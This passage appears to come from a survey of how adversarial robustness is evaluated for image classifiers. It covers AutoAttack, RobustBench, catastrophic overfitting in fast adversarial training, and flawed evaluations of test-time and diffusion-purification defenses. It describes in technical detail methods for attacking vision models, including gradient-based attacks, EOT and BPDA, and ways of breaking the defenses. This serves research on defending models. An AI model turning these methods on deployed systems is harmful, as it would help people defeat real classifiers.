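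Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, enough to cross the whole permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22 of the 100 steps, it counts the steps since the last checkpoint that raised the loss. If fewer than 75% did, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

The second part uses a variant of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

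$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The ratio is positive only when the network is wrong. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the true class's logit is 5, the ratio is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation roughly did, leaves the ratio at −0.5 but makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 89% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the new loss.

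Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, not counting randomized defenses. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

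The new scores also changed the ranking. One network had a published accuracy of 66.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, almost 20 points above the 47.0% published for minimax training. AutoAttack reduced that network to 26.9% and minimax training to 44.0%. The best single attack had reduced the first network to 29.1%, so per-input scoring accounted for about 2 points of its fall, one of the larger effects of per-input scoring in the study.

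AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness and calls it a popular benchmark.

### Why a fixed attack is not enough

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the best possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because for any given attack someone can build a fragile defense that stops it. AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defenses they studied and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. It also cannot run directly on many kinds of defense, such as detectors.

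The k-WTA defense shows how much a fixed attack can miss. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one k-WTA network from a claimed 52.4% to 18.50%. Running Square Attack 30 times per image instead of once reduced it to 7.40%. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for k-WTA reduced accuracy to 0.16%, though possibly on a different network, since the claimed accuracy of theirs was 50.0%. AutoAttack was enough to refute the claim but not to measure the remaining robustness. It later failed on a defense that combines several resolutions of an image.

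The argument against automation applies to a fixed program and does not rule out AI agents that study a particular defense and write an attack for it, as some now do.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard. Anyone who submits a model must have a public paper describing the method, and must share the trained weights so that the organizers can run the test themselves. In tests that limit the change to each pixel value, the limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

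The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defense:

- **Zero gradients.** Thermometer encoding is an example. BPDA can get around the problem, but it requires a substitute function suited to each defense.
- **Random behavior.** Randomness makes gradients noisy. The model may also label the same image differently on different runs, so robust accuracy needs another definition.
- **Optimization while classifying.** Defense-GAN is an example. Computing a gradient through the optimization is difficult or very expensive.

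Croce and colleagues expect most unproven defenses of these kinds to hinder attacks without adding much robustness, and no standard attack works reliably on all of them. They acknowledge that excluding these defenses may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift the exclusions if better tests appear. For now, a low-compute defense of an excluded type cannot enter the leaderboard even if it works.

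Because of the k-WTA case, AutoAttack gained a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Such a drop suggests gradient masking. The leaderboard accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack score.

In 2021, the best entries were still forms of PGD adversarial training, improved with extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. The top CIFAR-10 score was 66.56%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list, gives 71.1% for a 2023 network by Peng and others. The current leader, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 74% and also uses minimax training.

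### Testing the attack

To reject a mathematical proof, a reader only has to find a faulty step. To reject a robustness claim, critics usually had to build a working attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test that can find fault with an evaluation without breaking the defense. It plants adversarial examples in a modified copy of the network and checks whether the original attack finds them:

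1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the perturbation budget and some at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points.
3. Check that the new network separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it does not. Every edge point is now an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and gets a different label from the original image.
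4. Run the defense paper's own attack on the new network.

A sound attack should succeed on nearly every image, and the pass mark is 95%. As a control, the test also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries to the network. If random guessing does about as well as the attack, the result is weak evidence that the attack is sound.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed a test of whether their attacks could find planted adversarial examples. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of the two, the original attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. A coding error had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the error and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100% and cut the defense's accuracy from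 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense used a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two bad evaluations passed the test. One misused an otherwise sound attack by steering each image away from the network's predicted label rather than from its true label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this problem because the modified network makes no such errors on clean images. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

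An attack can therefore pass the test without being strong enough, but failing is good evidence that it is weak. Four of the improved attacks failed even though they had broken defenses, which suggests that still better attacks exist. The test's difficulty is also adjustable, and Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes, then comparing the result with random guessing. This gives a defense's designers some room to choose an easy test, although the comparison limits how easy they can make it.

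### Do real attackers work this way?

These methods mostly assume an attacker who knows the whole model and makes tiny changes to an image. Justin Gilmer and others objected in 2018 that real attackers are rarely limited to changes too small to notice. Giovanni Apruzzese and others argued in 2022 that real attackers rarely compute gradients, because simpler tricks work. If these critics are right, a high robustness score may have little to do with security in practice.

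Carlini and colleagues partly agree. They say that a defense meant for security should assume a realistic attacker, and they doubt that many people have a financial reason to fool self-driving cars. But they say that studying the worst case also helps researchers compare machine perception with human perception and find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search for the worst input is more likely to find it.

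They also defend the assumption that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defender may keep a secret if, like an encryption key, it is easy to replace and queries do not reveal it. Adding a fixed secret vector to a network's outputs would fail this standard, because an attacker could compare the outputs with the expected ones and subtract the difference.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defenses against an attacker who cannot see the model's weights but has some or all of the training data and can query the defense for labels. The attacker transfers adversarial examples from a substitute network, much as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016. Seven of the defenses improved security by less than 25% compared with no defense. Four of the nine, including k-WTA and Ensemble Diversity, were also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke with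 full access to the model.

Mahmood and colleagues also argue that robustness to white-box attacks does not guarantee robustness to black-box ones. Their apparent disagreement with Carlini and colleagues is mostly about wording. Transferred attacks can beat a model that masks its gradients, but an attacker with full access can use them too, so a model they beat is not robust in the white-box sense.

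The nine-defense study only partly settles the objection. Many real attackers would have little or none of the training data, and two of the defenses did better than the other seven. A defense that fails against an attacker with full access may still give some protection against a less capable one.

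## 2019 to 2024: cheaper training that held up, and how it fails

Some defenses that take little compute do make a network robust. Two methods from 2019 and 2020 kept the minimax objective but reduced the inner attack to roughly one gradient step. Their scores held up against attacks much stronger than those used in training, but only for perturbation budgets below a certain size.

### Free adversarial training

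One backward pass through a network can give both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels. Ordinary minimax training uses only one of the two each time. Shafahi and colleagues used both, in a method they called free adversarial training:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get both gradients.
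3. Change the weights to lower the loss. Change the perturbation by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat this on the same batch, typically eight times in all, before moving on to the next one.

The method makes an eighth as many passes over the dataset to keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, more repeats made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. With two repeats it scored 91.45% on clean images and 33.92% under 20-step PGD, and with eight it scored 85.96% and 46.82%.

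On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, free training reached 25.88% accuracy under PGD in 780 minutes, while seven-step minimax training reached 22.76% in 5,157 minutes. Free training also produced a robust ImageNet network in two days on four graphics processors. *Defense That Attacks* still used free training as its standard form of adversarial training in 2025.

### Fast training from a random start

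*Fast is better than free* returned to the single-step attack, FGSM, which most researchers had given up on for training. Free training starts each attack from a leftover perturbation that has nothing to do with the new images. The paper guessed that the useful part was simply starting somewhere other than the clean image, so it started from random noise η within the budget:

$$\delta = \Pi_S\left(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\right)\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$$

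The step size α was 1.25ε, or 10 levels for a budget of 8. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random step earlier, but theirs moved every pixel value up or down by the same amount and left less of the budget for the gradient step.

The paper also borrowed two general ways to speed up training, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first two rows are for a larger network with a 20-step attack, and the rest are for a ResNet-18 with a 50-step attack and ten restarts.

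| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step minimax, original | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |
| Free, original | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Seven-step minimax, with speed-ups | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, with speed-ups | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| One step, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |

The paper describes single-step training as equal to PGD training, but that holds only in comparison with the original PGD network, which had a different architecture and was tested against a weaker attack. With the same network and speed-ups, seven-step training scored 4.6 points higher than single-step training and took 5.7 times as long.

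Single-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, while the original minimax code took 4,966 minutes. Seven-step training with the speed-ups reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so using one step instead of seven made training less than three times faster. Most of the remaining difference came from the speed-ups and the smaller network.

The paper confirmed this robustness on small MNIST networks with the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, which doesn't depend on any attack. At a budget of 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of images for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. On ImageNet at 2/255, single-step training reached 43.43% accuracy under PGD after 12 hours of training, while free training reached 43.28% after 52 hours.

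### Catastrophic overfitting

The last row of the table shows how this kind of training fails. A network trained on single-step attacks can become fairly robust and then suddenly lose all its robustness. *Fast is better than free* named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Within a single epoch, around the 23rd, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

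Researchers who evaluated only with FGSM would therefore report that robustness had doubled. If they also saved whichever version of the network scored best against FGSM, they would keep the collapsed version and discard the robust one. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, note that FGSM accuracy can even exceed clean accuracy after a collapse, as it did for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM.

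A short multi-step attack can miss the collapse too. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every few batches and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD was as high as 86%. Its three steps of 2 levels each were too small to cross the permitted range.

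The training loss is little help in detecting this failure either. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust running average to the collapsed network. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% or more of its starting value.

Running FGSM with different step sizes takes little compute and can reveal a collapsed network. Teymourian and colleagues did this on a network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although the smaller change should be less harmful. The network had learned to handle perturbations of particular sizes and was fragile in between.

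### Why the collapse happens

FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image was no longer a good guide to the gradients around it.

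This happened even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter became an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. The paper could not trace the problem to particular filters in deep networks.

It is less clear why a random start helps. *Fast is better than free* credited the variety of perturbations it produces. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing ten-step PGD training so that every pixel value moved by exactly the full budget, which removes most of that variety. The network still scored 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They also trained with FGSM without a random start, using steps of 7 levels instead of 8. With early stopping, this scored 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with a random start. They concluded that a random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation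 smaller, because a gradient predicts the loss better over short distances.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a later method with larger perturbations also avoids the collapse in many settings. Researchers are still proposing causes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share.

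### Repairs, and the budgets at which they fail

A random start only raises the perturbation budget at which single-step training fails. On CIFAR-10, the largest budget that worked rose from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's repair, GradAlign, adds a penalty when nearby gradients point in different directions:

$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\,1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

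Reducing this penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as FGSM training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, without early stopping. The cost column is a rough estimate based on the number of passes and the reported slowdown, with 30 epochs of ordinary training counted as 1.

| Training | Cost | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
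|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Free | 3 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 6 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, two-step PGD worked slightly better than GradAlign and used about half as much compute. GradAlign was worth the extra compute at 16/255, where two-step PGD collapsed in some runs. GradAlign's accuracy also held up reasonably well under AutoAttack, at 44.54% for 8/255 and 20.56% for 16/255.

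Failure depends on the dataset as well as the perturbation budget. On SVHN, the street-number dataset, single-step training with a random start already fell to 0.00% accuracy under attack at 8/255. At 12/255, all five networks that used free training gave every image the same label, so they scored 18.50% both with and without an attack.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper repair, N-FGSM. It adds noise of up to twice the budget, takes one full gradient step from there, and does not clip the result:

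$$x' = x + \eta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon]$$

In an invented example, a pixel value is 120, the budget is 8, and the noise raises the value to 133. If the gradient is positive, N-FGSM trains on 141. Clipping to the budget would cancel the gradient step, because the pixel would be 128 with or without it. Because N-FGSM doesn't clip this way, its training images can differ from the originals by up to three times the budget per pixel, but the threat model still limits test attacks to the budget itself.

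De Jorge and colleagues report that N-FGSM matches or beats GradAlign and takes a third as long. Pan reprints benchmark results in which N-FGSM scores 47.77% and GradAlign 47.99% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) had already penalized curvature more directly. Its method searches for the point where a straight-line prediction of the loss is most wrong:

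$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\delta\in S}\left|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\,\right|$$

The training loss adds a multiple of γ and a second penalty on the predicted change, to keep the loss nearly straight and nearly flat. The search takes several gradient steps, though fewer than PGD training usually needs. With two steps, the method scored 44.50% at 8/255 on a larger network. Although the attack was different, Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this is meaningfully worse than their two-step PGD. ELLE, a later penalty of the same family, averaged 32.46% in the benchmark with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed.

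Repairs that work on the usual datasets can fail on others. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.90% accuracy for N-FGSM under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 35.54% for their own method, SORA, which adjusts the attack's step size to the curvature of the loss. They tried other settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without hurting results on other datasets. A method that needs a new search for settings on each dataset also takes more compute than its training time suggests.

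### Borrowing from certified training

By 2024, adding noise was the standard fix for smaller attack budgets, but larger ones still seemed to need an explicit penalty. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) took one from certified training, which produces networks whose robustness a program can prove. The paper's main tool, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. For example, suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The output is normally 0.4, but an attack could move it anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9. Repeating this calculation through all the layers gives an upper bound on the loss under any permitted attack.

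An attack gives a loss that is too low and IBP one that is too high, with the true worst case W somewhere between them. The method they studied most, Exp-IBP, trains on a mixture:

$$L_{\text{attack}} \le W \le L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad\qquad L_\alpha = L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

A network can resist the single-step attack and still have a large IBP loss, so catastrophic overfitting lowers the combined training loss less than it would lower the single-step loss alone. With suitable tuning, Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in the usual test settings, and in a few of them it matched or beat five-step PGD training. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbation budgets, shallower networks and longer training, IBP alone beat ten-step PGD training.

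These conditions were favorable, and IBP's bounds are so loose that training on them usually lowers clean accuracy a lot. De Palma and colleagues also proposed a simpler penalty, ForwAbs, which needs only one extra evaluation of the network and can also prevent the collapse.

### When the baseline is undertuned

A new method can also look better because researchers trained the old one badly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. Test accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined to 48.6% by the end. They called this gradual decline robust overfitting. Robustness on the training images keeps improving during it, whereas catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on both training and test images.

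At the time, the leading improvement on minimax training was TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Its published accuracy was 56.6%. With the same architecture and attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain minimax training by stopping it at its best point. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that the TRADES code stopped training at epoch 76, just after a cut in the learning rate at epoch 75. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage therefore came from stopping early.

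Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping could match the gains of nearly all recent variants of adversarial training. They used the test images to choose the stopping point, which can inflate a score, but the effect was small. In a separate test on a smaller network, choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images gave a score of 53.1% instead of 53.3%.

A stronger attack would not have exposed this mistake, because the overtrained baseline really was less robust. The remedy is to tune the baseline as carefully as the new method. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found another case in a paper on faster training, which reported 32.51% robust accuracy for three-step PGD training. Training with only two steps, they got 48.43% against a stronger attack, and they attributed the difference mainly to the step size and learning-rate schedule.

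Whether fast methods beat PGD training still depends on the baseline. In the benchmark that Pan reprints, plain PGD training scores 44.33% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 14 of the 19 published fast methods beat it by at least a point. Averaging the weights over the course of training raises the PGD score to 50.49%, which none of the 19 beats. Pan's own method, which resets a collapsing network to its averaged weights, also falls just short on CIFAR-10, at 50.45%. But on CIFAR-100 it scores 27.15%, against 26.90% for PGD training with averaging, in about half the time. That lead is small and comes from four runs with settings tuned to the dataset, but it was measured under a strong attack and against a well-tuned baseline.

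## 2021 to 2025: defenses that act at test time, and attacks that were wrong

Fast training methods still run an attack on every batch. Other defenses avoid the computation of minimax training by leaving training alone and doing extra work on each image at test time, when the model classifies it. Some of these, called purifiers, alter the image to remove any perturbation before it goes to an ordinary classifier. Others adjust the classifier's weights or internal activations to suit the image. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early purifiers. Athalye and colleagues broke the first and partly broke the second, but better generative models later revived the idea.

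### Why test-time defenses are hard to score

A test-time defense may run a network dozens or hundreds of times for a single image, and an attack has to repeat all of those runs at every step. If a defense makes 100 network calls, an attack with 200 steps that averages over 20 random draws at each step needs 400,000 forward-backward passes per image, compared with 200 for an attack on a plain classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked one such defense at 16 images per day on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 test images would take two months, so evaluators are tempted to use fewer images or fewer steps.

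The memory needed to compute a gradient also grows with the number of network calls, because software normally stores each call's intermediate results until it has worked back through them. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only the image after each call and recomputing the rest on the way back, which takes more time. Many evaluations instead used approximate gradients, most often from BPDA, which usually treats the purifier on the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged.

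*DiffAttack* (2023) lists randomness as another obstacle, along with memory use and vanishing or exploding gradients. An attack on a randomized defense has to average gradients over many random draws (EOT), and one run per image may not give a reliable score.

### Nine defenses, re-measured

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on each test image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, except in the row for the correction of internal activations, where the budget was 2/255. The 34.5% in that row comes from a reproduction, while the original paper reported 50%.

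| What the defense does at test time | Slowdown | Claimed | Re-measured | Same classifier, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a stable differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Lowers confidence in all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
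| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes the image look clean to a detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores structure learned from image comparisons | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

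All nine papers had overstated their defense's robustness. Four of the defenses made an already robust classifier slightly less robust. Some of those losses are only one or two percentage points on about 1,000 images, so they are better evidence of no effect than of harm. The last defense in the table made a fragile classifier considerably more robust, but its robust accuracy of 33.7% is still well below what minimax training achieves, and each prediction took 176 times as long.

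Two of the inflated scores involved a default setting in AutoAttack that returns the original image when the attack fails. Both papers ran AutoAttack on the plain classifier and then tested the defended one on the resulting images. Because the plain classifiers were already robust, the attack failed on most images, so most of the test images were clean. The differential-equation defense had 60.9% accuracy on these images. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead kept the most damaging perturbation for each image, even if it had not fooled the plain classifier.

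The defense that raises a classifier's confidence in its first guess could not have worked even in principle, because it doesn't change the predicted label. The defended classifier therefore has essentially the same adversarial examples as the plain one. The defense only flattens the loss that attacks try to increase. An attack that uses only the predicted label reduced the accuracy of both classifiers to 66.6%.

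The slowest defense cleans the image in several stages. In the paper that introduced it, one-step attacks often beat multi-step ones, which was a warning sign. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate and final images, ran the attack for 1,000 iterations, and cut accuracy to 3.7%. No single attack worked best against all nine defenses. Croce and colleagues recommend trying transferred attacks, gradient-free attacks and attacks on the full defense, and checking whether the defended model does any better than the same model without the defense.

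### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model as a purifier, which they called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the attacked image:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\; x_{\text{attacked}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

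The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the object recognizable. For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, which makes the typical noise on a pixel value roughly five times the largest change the attacker may make.

DiffPure needs no adversarial training and works with existing classifiers, although Nie and colleagues concede that it is too slow for real-time use. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, they reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best minimax-trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figures were 40.93% and 37.89%. DiffPure also seemed to hold up better against attacks that the minimax-trained networks had not been trained on. When attacks were limited by the Euclidean length of the change,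 one version of DiffPure kept 70.9% accuracy, while a network trained against per-pixel changes kept 19.2%. The attacks were run on 512 images, so the random error is about 2 points.

To save memory, Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backward through the purification instead of storing every step. These gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) took gradients from a shorter purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, then tested the resulting images on the full defense.

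| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, gradients from a shorter purifier | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT, gradients from a shorter purifier | 46.84% |

*ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing to compute the full gradient and measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 45.83%. This moved DiffPure from 5 points ahead of minimax training to about 19 points behind. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's tests.

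AutoAttack was a much weaker attack here than plain PGD with EOT, although it is usually the stronger one against ordinary classifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a simple explanation for BPDA's failure. Unlike JPEG compression, a diffusion purifier makes large changes even to clean images, so treating it as if it left the image unchanged gives a poor gradient.

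Nie and colleagues had also tested a version that removes the noise without further randomness, and it kept only 39.86% accuracy. They suggested that randomness makes the defense more robust, but it could equally have made the attack less effective. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that such randomness has raised concerns about gradient masking. The later scores of about 46% suggest that much of the 31-point difference came from gradient masking.

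### One try or ten

Averaging gradients can fail against a very random defense. Suppose brightening a pixel fools half of the possible purifications and darkening it fools the other half. The average gradient is then near zero, although either change would succeed half the time. *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, avoids this by giving more weight to purifications that share a weakness.

They also object to testing each attacked image only once. If a random defense mislabels an image with probability p, an attacker who submits it n times succeeds at least once with probability

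$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an attack has a 20% chance of success on each try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 89%. For DiffPure, 46.3% of the images fooled the defense on some tries but not others, and a single trial overstated robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points.

Whether an attacker should get ten tries depends on the threat model. Someone trying to get past a login needs only one success, but the system may block repeated attempts. Requiring a correct label on every try also penalizes mistakes that involve no attack. DiffPure labeled clean images correctly 90.98% of the time, but it labeled only 76.56% of them correctly on every repeated trial. A classifier without randomness would score the same on both measures.

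In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in earlier attack code, including Wang and colleagues' own. Some attacks averaged too few random draws. In others, rounding could make the backward pass run the denoiser at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. After they fixed these problems, robustness fell below 17.19% when an attack needed only one of its repeated tries to succeed. They argue that the denoiser is itself a network with adversarial examples, so an accurate gradient can steer it toward images that fool the classifier. In their tests, attacks with special additions, such as *DiffAttack*'s extra losses on intermediate images, were weaker than standard attacks with correct gradients.

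Letting several purified copies vote on the label restored some robustness. Kassis and colleagues then reduced accuracy to nearly 0%, even with voting, with smooth perturbations that change neighboring pixels together. Their attack limits how different the picture looks rather than how much each pixel value changes, so it does not refute claims of robustness to changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. But it counts against the broader hope that purification protects against any kind of attack.

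*TARO* (2026) confirms the collapse, reporting 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under this attack on CIFAR-10. It also reports that its own new purifier remains substantially more robust, but the attack was built for older purifiers, so this is weak evidence until someone tests the new one with an attack designed for it.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that avoids most of these drawbacks. It needs no adversarial training, and its basic version classifies an image in a single pass through one network. The design is inspired by the small movements of the human eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same scene.

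The defense first makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. For each resolution d, it shrinks the image, adds noise, enlarges it again and adds more noise:

$$x_d = \mathrm{Up}\left(\mathrm{Down}(x, d) + \eta_1\right) + \eta_2$$

It also shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color. The network receives all four copies as a single image with 12 color channels instead of 3.

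Next, a small classifier on each of the network's layers makes its own prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack that makes the last layers see a car usually leaves the middle layers still seeing a dog. The final answer should therefore depend on many layers, without letting one badly fooled layer outvote the rest. A plain average fails at this, as an invented example with three layers shows:

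| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Layer 3, fooled | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | −0.3 |

Their alternative, CrossMax, works in three steps:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores. The rows become (0, −2, −4), (0, −1, −6) and (−12, 0, −12), so layer 3 no longer gains from its very high score for "dog".
2. Subtract each class's highest score from its column. This changes only the "car" column, to 0, −2 and −8.
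3. For each class, take the k-th highest score. With k = 2, the results are 0 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "cat" wins.

The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The defense used k = 3 across the layers of one network and the median when it combined several networks.

The strongest version combined three networks and scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, under the AutoAttack setting for random defenses. The leading minimax-trained networks on RobustBench scored 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding a little single-step adversarial training raised the combined version's scores to 78.13% and 51.28%, higher than both of those networks.

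The CIFAR-10 test used only 128 images, so the random error was about 4 points. RobustBench also excludes randomized defenses like this one. On CIFAR-100, the paper's results table lists 37.32% after the second attack in the suite. The 48.16% apparently comes from feeding the attacked images back to the network with fresh randomness. At 37.32%, the defense without adversarial training was behind the CIFAR-100 leader.

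### Why human-looking attacks misled

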